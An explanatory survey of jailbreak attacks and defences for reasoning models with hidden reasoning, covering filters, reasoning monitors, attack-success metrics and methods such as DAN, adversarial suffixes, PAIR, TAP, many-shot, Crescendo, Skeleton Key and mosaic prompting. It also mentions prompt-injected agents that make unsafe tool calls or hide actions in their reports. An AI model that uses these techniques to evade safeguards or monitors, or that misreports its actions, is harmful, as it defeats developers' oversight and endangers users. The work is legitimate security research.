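# Jailbreak defences in reasoning models with hidden reasoning

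## Reasoning models, hidden reasoning and what counts as a bypass

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Depending on the problem, it may range from a few hundred tokens (words or fragments of words) to tens of thousands. Longer reasoning tends to give better answers on hard problems. Test-time compute is the computation used to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used in training.

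OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see a model-written summary instead of the chain of thought, partly because it wanted to keep the chain of thought for monitoring. Anthropic and Google also adopted this practice. Hidden reasoning is a chain of thought that the provider withholds from the user, and a reasoning summary is the shortened account shown in its place.

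A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Whether hiding the reasoning makes jailbreaks harder depends on what the attacker wants and on what counts as a success. Both are easier to explain once we have followed a single request through the system.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a commercial reasoning model for help producing a toxin. Before the model writes anything, the provider can block the request with an input filter, a separate classifier that reads what the user sent. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guidance page for software developers, describes sorting requests by risk and, for a user the company suspects, withholding the reply while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the user gets no text.

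If the request gets through, the model writes its chain of thought. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, matters at this stage. The model generates its answer from both the request and the chain of thought, so any conclusion it reaches about the request in its reasoning tends to carry over into the answer.

An output filter, another separate classifier, then reads the answer and can block it. Real systems are more complicated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, describes a two-tier misuse monitor that scans both the user's messages and the model's. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then blocks any response it classifies as being in a prohibited category. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that works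 on the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it generates text. When those numbers resemble the ones that precede harmful content, the system pauses the reply until a second check has examined it.

None of these filters needs the chain of thought as text, but a reasoning monitor does. This is a separate system that reads the hidden reasoning for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. OpenAI runs one on Astra, and the monitor receives the chain of thought along with the model's actions and the conversation. It checks whether the model oversteps the user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission, while the misuse monitor remains mostly responsible for catching users with bad intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the reasoning monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the model's work.

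The user receives the answer with a few traces of the reasoning behind it, such as a token count and, if the developer asks for one, a summary. A sample reply in *Reasoning models*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The user pays for all of them but can read only the other 162. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent documentation for the Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty field.

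The provider may also return an encrypted reasoning block, which is a full copy of the hidden reasoning that only the provider can decrypt. Software on the user's computer keeps the block and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic includes one with each block of reasoning, and OpenAI supplies them to developers who do not let it store their conversations.

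OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. Developers who use it receive the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them not to show to end users. Whoever runs an open-weight model also decides whether to add filters, so an attacker with a copy only has to get past its refusal training.

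### Three things an attacker may want

Attackers usually want a harmful final answer, such as instructions for making a toxin. Hiding the reasoning does not withhold that answer, but it does remove feedback. Attackers who can read the chain of thought after a failed attempt can often see what prompted the refusal and rewrite the request around it. Without it, they have only the refusal to go on. OpenAI gives its internal testers access to Astra's chain of thought and to its unpublished safeguard policies, and reports that this gives them a significant advantage in finding and refining jailbreaks, though it does not separate the effects of the two. Hiding the reasoning should therefore slow these attackers down, but it does not rule out a successful jailbreak.

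The harmful content may instead exist only in the reasoning. A model can work through the chemistry in its chain of thought, conclude that it should not help, and write a polite refusal. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, point out that an attacker who sees the reasoning could take detailed unsafe instructions from it even though the final answer looks safe. Hiding the reasoning is then itself a defence, and possibly the only one, since an output filter that reads only the answer would pass the refusal. To bypass this defence, the attacker has to extract the reasoning by getting the model to repeat it in the answer, finding it in a summary that reveals too much, or opening the encrypted copy. Providers treat extraction as a separate threat. Anthropic warns developers that several Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their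 internal reasoning in the answer, and it puts these refusals in their own category.

Extracting hidden reasoning counts as a jailbreak only when the recovered text contains help that the developer meant the model to refuse. Most hidden reasoning concerns ordinary tasks such as debugging and spreadsheet work, and an outsider who recovers it gets something the provider wanted to keep hidden but no dangerous help.

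A bypass can also lead to a harmful action. Companies now deploy reasoning models as agents with access to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line, and the models can use these tools partway through their reasoning. An attacker may want the agent to delete files, move money or break into a network. The attacker is sometimes the user, but is often a third party who uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task.

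Wu and colleagues gave open-weight models simulated tools and material containing planted instructions, then counted how often the models made unsafe tool calls in the middle of their reasoning. With an allowance of 100 reasoning tokens, one model, Phi-4-reasoning, avoided every unsafe call. With 8,000 tokens, it avoided about 87%. These percentages are not reliable estimates for commercial agents, because the tools were simulated through the prompt and the models had no built-in tool use. But commercial agents share the underlying problem that a tool call takes effect whether or not anyone outside can read the reasoning that led to it.

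Hiding the reasoning may make this third case slightly worse. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, so the provider is hiding the reasoning from the person with the most interest in noticing that the agent is following injected instructions. The final answer may not reveal the problem either, because an agent can report that it has finished the task without mentioning an email it sent along the way. This is why OpenAI scores the model's actions as well as its final message in agent tests.

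A report that someone has "broken" a reasoning model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these things happened. A model can keep its reasoning hidden and still produce a harmful answer, or refuse every harmful question and still follow instructions in a malicious web page.

### Measuring how often an attack works

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Because there are thousands of answers to read, another language model, known as the judge, usually decides which are harmful. Wu and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4o-mini to classify replies to unsafe requests as compliance or refusal.

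Some judges flag harmless replies and others miss harmful ones, so two research groups can report quite different attack success rates for the same set of answers. A jailbroken model may still give a vague or wrong answer, which counts as a success if the judge checks only whether the model complied. OpenAI has its judge check whether the response could meaningfully facilitate harm, which is a harder standard for the attacker to meet. A judge that sees only final answers will count a refusal as a successful defence even when the chain of thought before it contains the full harmful instructions.

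OpenAI ran its published jailbreak tests of Astra on the model alone, without the production filters, so the scores measure only its refusal training. One test used a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Older models therefore do badly on it, and OpenAI cautions that their scores are not representative of ordinary traffic. A fixed set also tends to make any newer defence look stronger than it is, because the prompts cannot change in response to it. An adaptive attack, which someone designs against a particular defence and revises as the defence responds, is a harder test.

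An attacker may need only one success, so a defence that stops most attempts can still fail against someone who tries many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if a hypothetical defence stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 500, that chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The attacker should expect around five successes.

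For this reason, a rate per attempt and a rate over many attempts can leave very different impressions of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes both an average success rate per attempt for prompt injections by an automated attacker and a worst-case score for jailbreaks, in which the model must withstand every attempt in a given budget. For Astra, OpenAI published an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. The test used 1,810 selected prompt injections. Averaged across scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, those figures would correspond to roughly 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, which would make both models look nearly safe.

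Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 500 prompts in the invented example are minor rewordings of ten ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The attacker then has only ten independent chances, and the probability of at least one success drops to just under 10%. Dependence can also help the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so attempt 400 may have much better odds than attempt 1, and an idea that works once will probably work again.

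Account bans lower the attacker's chance of success by limiting *n*, the number of attempts. If the provider closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, one account gives the attacker about an 18% chance, and reaching 500 attempts takes 25 accounts. OpenAI has a similar policy of warning organisations whose traffic repeatedly crosses its risk thresholds and cutting off their access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. It can also block individual users. It may suspend access over suspicious cybersecurity activity too, for a whole organisation if that organisation has not labelled its users individually. Bans work only if a blocked user cannot simply open another account, a weakness OpenAI itself raises with developers. They also depend on a filter noticing the failed attempts.

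A count of successful jailbreaks doesn't show how widely each one works. Some work on one request and have to be rebuilt for the next, while a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology, without rebuilding. OpenAI reasons that a person trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer of defence than about a method that keeps working. That seems right for biology, where the laboratory work is long and often goes wrong. The same reasoning is less reassuring in cybersecurity, where one good answer might complete an attack, and OpenAI does track individual failures there that would unlock an important step.

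Some universal jailbreak probably exists for any current model, as OpenAI concedes, so it may be more useful to ask how much time, money or computing it takes to find one. Red teams, which are authorised to attack a system in order to measure and improve its defences, can report how many hours skilled people worked, or how much money was spent, before they found a universal jailbreak. Automated searches can be measured in computing time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in units equivalent to Nvidia's A100 chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This figure measures how hard the defender searched, and an attacker might need far less time or far more. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of the Astra testing used 200,000 such hours, counting the model under attack but not the models attacking it.

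## 2022 to 2024: jailbreaks against chat models and the first defences

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users began sharing ways around its refusals almost at once. The most famous was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user wrote a long prompt telling ChatGPT to play a character without rules, who would answer questions that ChatGPT normally refused. Chat models of this period answered directly, with no long chain of thought for a provider to hide. DAN only had to get past refusal training and, in some products, a filter.

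In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts behind them contributed only once, but 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded on about 95% of test questions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for over 240 days. A fair share of these successes were probably mild, because the questions covered 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, including legal advice and political lobbying as well as malware.

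OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against known jailbreak prompts. After an update on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the collected prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues then reworded the most effective ones. Changing 1% of the words raised their success rate from 48% to 52%, changing 5% raised it to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. The update seems to have blocked particular wordings more than the methods behind them.

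### Why refusal training failed

Much of the later work starts from an explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023). Wei and colleagues argued that jailbreaks result from the way developers train chat models, and they suggested two causes.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023) identified competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other. For example, a developer might train a bookshop's assistant never to give away the ending of a novel. A customer who wants the ending could ask it to play a gossip who starts every reply with a delighted yes. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal would then be a very odd way to continue. The DAN prompt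 exploited the same conflict, with detailed instructions about the character and a fixed opening for its replies.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns far more abilities from its initial training on a huge body of text than its refusal training covers. The bookshop assistant may have learned not to reveal endings from plain English questions alone. If a customer asks in Morse code, the model may be able to read the question, but it hasn't learned to refuse questions in that form.

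Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, most of them built on these two ideas, against 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any that addressed the request as a success, whether or not it was accurate. Making GPT-4 begin with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a bare greeting, which is decent evidence that the agreeable wording caused the difference. Combining several simple tricks worked much better, and the best combination succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4. An attacker who could choose the best method for each request succeeded on all 32, for both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests not seen while designing the attacks, such an attacker succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3.

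Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. It even refused a harmless question phrased as role play. But other methods succeeded on every request, so this training did not stop attackers who were willing to try something else.

Wei and colleagues expected scale alone to fail as a defence, though some people hoped that smarter models would understand what an attacker intended. In one of their examples, the more capable model was easier to attack. Base64 encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 mostly could not follow Base64 requests, so its replies were confused. GPT-4 could follow them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

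The prediction about scale has held up fairly well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compared models from a public attack competition and found only a weak link between general ability and resistance to jailbreaks. Scores on a hard science benchmark accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credited later improvements to companies' deliberate spending on safeguards, though his team had still jailbroken every model it tried.

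The two causes are less settled. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses them, and offers evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that a model resists individually but not when combined. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. Wei and colleagues had acknowledged that their own evidence was indirect, because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models.

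### Attacks written by machines

Until mid-2023 a good jailbreak took human ingenuity, and researchers who tried to find them by automatic search had mostly failed. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made the search work. They left the harmful request as it was and added a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually looked like gibberish. A program chose the tokens to minimise

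−log P(agreeable opening | request + suffix),

which means making it as likely as possible that the model would start by agreeing. The program ignored the rest of the answer, on the bet that a model which has started to agree will carry on. This is the competing-objectives weakness again, except that optimisation replaces the human author.

The search needs the model's parameters, so an attacker can run it directly only on a model they have a copy of. Commercial providers kept their parameters secret, but many of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight chat models, also worked on commercial models. Across 388 harmful requests, at least one suffix succeeded for 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8.0%. The figures for OpenAI's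 models may be high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs.

The suffixes became less effective over time. Filters that measure how improbable a text is can easily spot gibberish, and Zou and colleagues had warned the main companies before publishing. In their test, suffixes tuned on Vicuna alone had worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, later tested suffix prompts that worked on Vicuna against a newer version of GPT-4, and 4% succeeded. The two groups used different requests and judges, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

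PAIR, an attack by Chao and colleagues, produces ordinary readable text. One language model writes a jailbreak, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the exchange to revise the jailbreak. With at most 90 attempts per request, PAIR succeeded on 48% of 100 harmful requests against GPT-4, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 4% against a small Llama 2 chat model from Meta, and none against Claude 2. Successes against GPT-4 took about 24 attempts on average, whereas the suffix search used around 256,000 queries for each request.

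Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, improved on PAIR with a method called TAP. In each round, the attacking model writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluator discards any that are off-topic before they reach the target. The highest-scoring attempts go forward to the next round. On 50 harmful requests to GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% and PAIR on 60%, and TAP needed fewer attempts. Branching into several variations mattered most, and removing it cut success against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%.

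In PAIR and TAP, an attacking model uses the target's replies to failed attempts to improve its next prompts. Attempts are cheap. Chao and colleagues put the average cost of a jailbreak on Vicuna at under three cents. Both methods use only the target's final answers, so hiding its reasoning would not remove the feedback they rely on.

### Long prompts and long conversations

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023 this was typically about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and a year later some models accepted a million or more. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that longer windows made a new attack possible, in which the attacker fills the prompt with invented dialogues where an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. On Claude 2.0, five dialogues had no effect,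 but 256 worked consistently. The dialogues didn't have to be about the same subject as the real question if they were varied enough, which makes the attack more practical because someone looking for weapon instructions is unlikely to have a collection of them to use as examples.

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues found that its strength follows a power law. For *n* examples,

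−E[log P(harmful answer)] = *C n*^(−α) + *K*.

The left side is the average improbability of the harmful answer on a logarithmic scale, so a lower value means a more successful attack. *C* sets how improbable the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly that falls as examples are added, and *K* is the lower limit. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve. Larger models tended to have a higher α, presumably because they are better at learning from examples.

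The formula also explains why more refusal training gave only limited protection. Standard safety training raised the starting point, *C*, but did not lower α. If training doubles *C*, and we ignore the floor, the attacker can return to the old level by using 2^(1/α) times as many examples. With an invented α of 0.5, that is four times as many, so an attack that needed 64 dialogues would need 256. Anil and colleagues also trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to this attack, but long enough prompts still worked.

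Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's blog post about the same research, one technique for classifying and modifying prompts cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. Anthropic thought variations of the attack might still evade detection. It later put much more work into Constitutional Classifiers, which check text outside the model.

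Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers published the same month, is harder to spot than many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds of harmful exchanges. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe how the attacker opens with an innocent question related to the goal and moves closer over several turns, each time referring back to something the model has just written. No single message needs to look harmful, so an input filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect.

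An automated version of Crescendo succeeded at least once in ten tries on 49 of 50 harmful tasks against GPT-4, and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. The average success rate per try was 56% for GPT-4 and 83% for Gemini Pro. GPT-4 judged the attempts, with a second round of checks on its verdicts and some manual review.

A smaller experiment shows why the gradual approach works. The researchers tried to get the largest Llama 2 model, whose word probabilities they could read, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. After two preparatory questions, the probability that the model would begin to comply was 99.9%. Without the first question, it was 17.3%. When the researchers kept both questions but named the word in the final request, instead of referring back to the model's reply, it fell below 1%. The model was far more likely to comply when the request built on its own text than when the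 user spelled out the same request.

Russinovich and colleagues also noted that existing benchmarks used only single-turn jailbreaks, so a model could score well on all of them without being tested against a multi-turn attack like Crescendo.

In June 2024, Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* described a much blunter attack. The user persuades the model to add to its rules rather than drop them, so that it answers dangerous requests with a warning instead of refusing. If the model accepts the new rule, the user can ask for anything directly, which makes Skeleton Key a universal jailbreak. The attack works because the model treats a user's message as authority to change its rules.

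Microsoft tested the attack in April and May 2024 and found that it worked on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The company published no success rates, but reported that these models complied fully with every task it tried, on subjects from explosives to self-harm. GPT-4, unlike the newer GPT-4o, resisted unless the new rule arrived in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Microsoft took GPT-4's resistance as evidence that teaching a model to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's helps.

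### Filters and training on internal representations

Microsoft advised against relying on the model alone to stop Skeleton Key. It recommended an input filter, a system message telling the model to resist attempts to change its rules, an output filter, and a separate system to detect patterns of abuse. Commercial reasoning models still run behind similar layers, but the filters available in 2023 and 2024 were weak.

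Shen and colleagues tested three external safeguards against the shared jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool for developers worked best, but it lowered the attack success rate by only 9 percentage points. The other two lowered it by 3 and 2 points.

In December 2023 Meta released a more capable filter as an open-weight model. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained to classify both users' prompts and models' answers against a list of risks. The original list had six categories, including violence, illegal weapons and criminal planning, and developers could change it by rewriting the classifier's instructions. On standard moderation benchmarks, Llama Guard matched or beat the tools then available.

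Those benchmarks did not include an attacker trying to get past Llama Guard. Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP again with Llama Guard screening the answers and replacing any it classified as unsafe with a refusal. The table gives the share of requests on which TAP succeeded, followed by the average number of attempts sent to the model.

| Model under attack | No filter | With Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
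| GPT-4 | 90%, 28.8 attempts | 84%, 27.2 attempts |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84%, 22.5 attempts | 80%, 33.9 attempts |
| GPT-4o | 94%, 16.2 attempts | 96%, 50.0 attempts |
| PaLM 2 | 98%, 16.2 attempts | 78%, 28.1 attempts |
| Gemini Pro | 96%, 12.4 attempts | 90%, 15.0 attempts |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60%, 116.2 attempts | 44%, 107.9 attempts |

For GPT-4o, the filter tripled the attacker's work without lowering the success rate. The extra work could still help if the provider bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests. Part of the problem was that Llama Guard missed many jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared it with human experts on 100 prompts and answers, about half of them jailbreaks, and it failed to recognise 47% of the jailbreaks.

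A filter that is weaker than the model also cannot flag an encoded answer it is unable to read, a problem Wei and colleagues had raised. Later researchers took up related concerns and proved that filters have limits.

Output filters caught some outputs that refusal training let through. When Russinovich and colleagues tried Crescendo by hand on the Gemini chat service, the model complied with all ten tasks, but a filter intervened on two, a drug recipe and a sexual scene. They confirmed this by running the same model without the filter. An output filter can catch a harmful answer however innocent the conversation leading to it looked, which is an advantage against gradual attacks.

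Another group of defences worked on the model's internal activations, or representations. In June 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, from a team again led by Zou, introduced a method called circuit breakers. It trains a model so that its representations of harmful text point in a different direction from the original model's, while its representations of harmless text stay the same. If the trained model starts a harmful answer, its output breaks down before the answer becomes useful. The team also tested a simpler alternative, which leaves the representations unchanged and stops the model when a detector recognises a harmful one. The activation classifier that OpenAI now uses on GPT-6 Astra is closer to this second design.

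Circuit breakers are attractive because they do not have to recognise the attack. A role play, a gibberish suffix and an encoded request may look nothing alike, but each succeeds only if the model writes harmful text. In early tests, a variety of single-turn attacks that the model had not seen in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average.

Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate after a few simple changes to an existing attack. The attack alters the numbers the model converts its input into, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot do. The result is therefore serious for open-weight models but less so for hosted services.

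*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks, which needed no such access, succeeded 54.2% of the time against a circuit-breaker model. The automated judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the researchers also carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that they worked. The likely explanation is again mismatched generalisation, since the protection extended to new single-turn attacks but not to long conversations.

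### The position in mid-2024

By the middle of 2024, developers could usually stop an attack once they knew about it, but a defence that worked against a fixed set of prompts often failed when someone attacked it directly. Mehrotra and colleagues showed the difference that May, when they extended their tests to the newly released GPT-4o. They tried 50 suffix prompts that had worked on Vicuna, and none succeeded. TAP, an attack method that revised its prompts in response to GPT-4o's answers, succeeded on 94% of requests.

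Claude 3 Opus resisted better, but it too was more vulnerable to direct attacks than to copied ones. Of 45 jailbreaks that TAP had developed against GPT-4, only 5 worked when copied to Claude. When TAP attacked Claude directly, it succeeded on 60% of requests, though it needed an average of 116 attempts. Of the nine models in the study, only the small Llama 2 chat model kept TAP's success rate low, at 4%.

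## 2023 to 2026: why a filter on the output can miss harmful content

Llama Guard may have failed because it was a small model, and a larger or better-trained filter might have caught what it missed. From 2023, several groups of theorists asked whether any filter, however well trained, could reliably catch harmful content. Their answers are mostly negative, but they rest on assumptions that real attackers, models and filters only partly meet.

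### Answers that a filter cannot read

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that judges the meaning of an answer, such as whether it explains how to commit tax fraud. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer in a way the user can reverse, for example by encrypting it. The rewritten answer is as harmful as the original because the user ends up with the same information, so the filter should block both.

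Under this requirement, a consistent filter has to allow every text or none. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some reversible rewriting turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter cannot determine whether the user has that rewriting in mind, so to be safe it must block the permitted text too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

The proof's standard is so strict that even a soup recipe is suspect, because somebody might hold a code that turns it into instructions for a toxin. But anyone with a code that specific would more or less need to have the instructions already. In practice, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged, attackers do not know the answer in advance, so they need a general-purpose way to rewrite text, such as a cipher. Enciphered text usually looks like nonsense, so a filter can stop it by blocking any unreadable text.

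Some theory supports this reply. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the computer scientist Greg Gluch, describes a defence for classifiers that are allowed to abstain. The classifier abstains if it finds two rules that both fit its training examples but disagree about the new input, because the examples then don't determine the answer. If the true rule belongs to a known and limited family, the classifier rarely abstains on ordinary inputs and rarely gets a manipulated one wrong.

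Nobody has such a well-defined set of rules for harmful language. A chatbot filter that blocked all unreadable text would also hinder people who work with encoded data. It couldn't limit that disruption to dangerous subjects, because it couldn't identify the subject of text it couldn't read.

The argument also assumes that the model encodes its answer accurately. Models in 2023 often made mistakes in this kind of exact work, though Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to fix that. The strict result covers only filters that read nothing but the answer. A monitor that reads both sides of the conversation, like the one on GPT-6 Astra, may detect the request to encode.

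Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to answers that contain computer code. The theorem implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether the program will behave in some forbidden way. Strictly, it applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Antivirus software faces much the same difficulty in practice, but people still find it useful.

### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

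Glukhov and colleagues also described mosaic prompting, an attack that needs no disguise. The user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards.

The bookshop assistant from the earlier example must never give away the ending of a novel. A customer is curious about a murder mystery with eight guests in a country house, and she has gathered from reviews that the murderer is left-handed, came by train and knew about the will. In three separate conversations, she asks which guests are left-handed, which came by train and which knew about the will. The assistant names four guests each time, and only the doctor is on all three lists, so she can work out that he is the murderer. No single answer gives away the ending, so even a perfect filter that checks answers one at a time would have no grounds to block any of them.

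The attack worked because the customer already knew how the pieces fitted together. Without that knowledge, the attack can be useless. A model that may write single letters can in principle spell out any text, but only for a user who knows which letters to ask for. The danger therefore depends on how much of the required expertise is in assembling the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues gave the example of ransomware, where each function can be ordinary code. A competent programmer could probably combine the functions, but a beginner in biology might not know what to ask. The researchers also warned that a user may be able to get the overall plan from the model itself.

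A provider could rule out mosaics by approving every possible input and output in advance, but this would turn the model into a large lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommended treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers accept flaws they cannot remove and rely on access controls and user monitoring.

### How much a safe answer gives away

If harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, it makes more sense to measure what the attacker has learned than to judge each answer. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed such a measure. Let *q* be a forbidden question, *a*\* its correct answer and *h* the record of the attacker's exchanges with the model. The leakage is

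*p*(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) × log [*p*(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) / *p*(*a*\* | *q*)],

where *p*(*a*\* | *q*) is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchanges and *p*(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) is the confidence afterwards. The logarithm measures how much the confidence has grown. The factor in front reduces the score when the attacker is still unsure. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is the same ninefold increase as going from 10% to 90%, but it is much less useful to the attacker.

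In the murder mystery, the customer starts with a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly. The leakage is 0.25 bits after one list, 1 bit after two and 3 bits after all three. If the bookshop scored each conversation separately against her original one-in-eight chance, it would record 0.25 bits each time. The total would be 0.75 bits, a quarter of what the three lists leak together.

Glukhov and colleagues then automated the attack. A small model broke each forbidden question into innocuous ones, put them to a larger model and combined the answers. The researchers took the forbidden questions from a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, keeping only those that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 also screened the small model's questions and the larger model's answers. For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, the jailbreak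 method in which one model keeps revising its prompts.

| Method and attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions, Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Harmless questions, Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR, Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

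Harmless questions leaked more than PAIR in every pairing, although the chemistry difference for Mistral could easily be chance. Picking the right option in a test is also much easier than making a weapon. The number of flags may matter more to a provider than the amount leaked. At these rates, an attacker who wanted answers to 100 biology questions would set off the filter about 34 times with Mistral but only three times with Llama. Monitoring might well catch an attacker who used Mistral but miss one who used Llama.

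A provider could also limit the leakage directly. In one method that Glukhov and colleagues analysed, the model gives its real answer with probability

*t* = (permitted leakage) / (worst-case leakage),

up to a maximum of 1, and otherwise returns nothing. If the most revealing question could leak 3 bits and the provider tolerates 0.3, the model answers one time in ten. Honest users whose questions go through this mechanism lose nine-tenths of its usefulness too. Keeping the total to 0.3 bits over ten questions is harsher still. In the simplest case each answer may leak 0.03 bits, so the model answers one time in a hundred.

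Other methods may lose less useful information, but Glukhov and colleagues proved that they all lose some. Under a tight limit, an honest user can learn a lot only if the knowledge they want differs from what an attacker wants, or if the answers push an attacker towards permitted conclusions. A vaccine researcher will often want the same knowledge as an attacker. The limit treats every user as a potential attacker, though, so a provider that can verify its users could relax it for some of them.

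### A filter with less computing power than the model

Blocking unreadable text helps only if disguised text looks different from ordinary text. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that the two can look the same to a filter much weaker than the model it guards.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. It locks up a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. The maker multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solution is

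*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row, and extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker has a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

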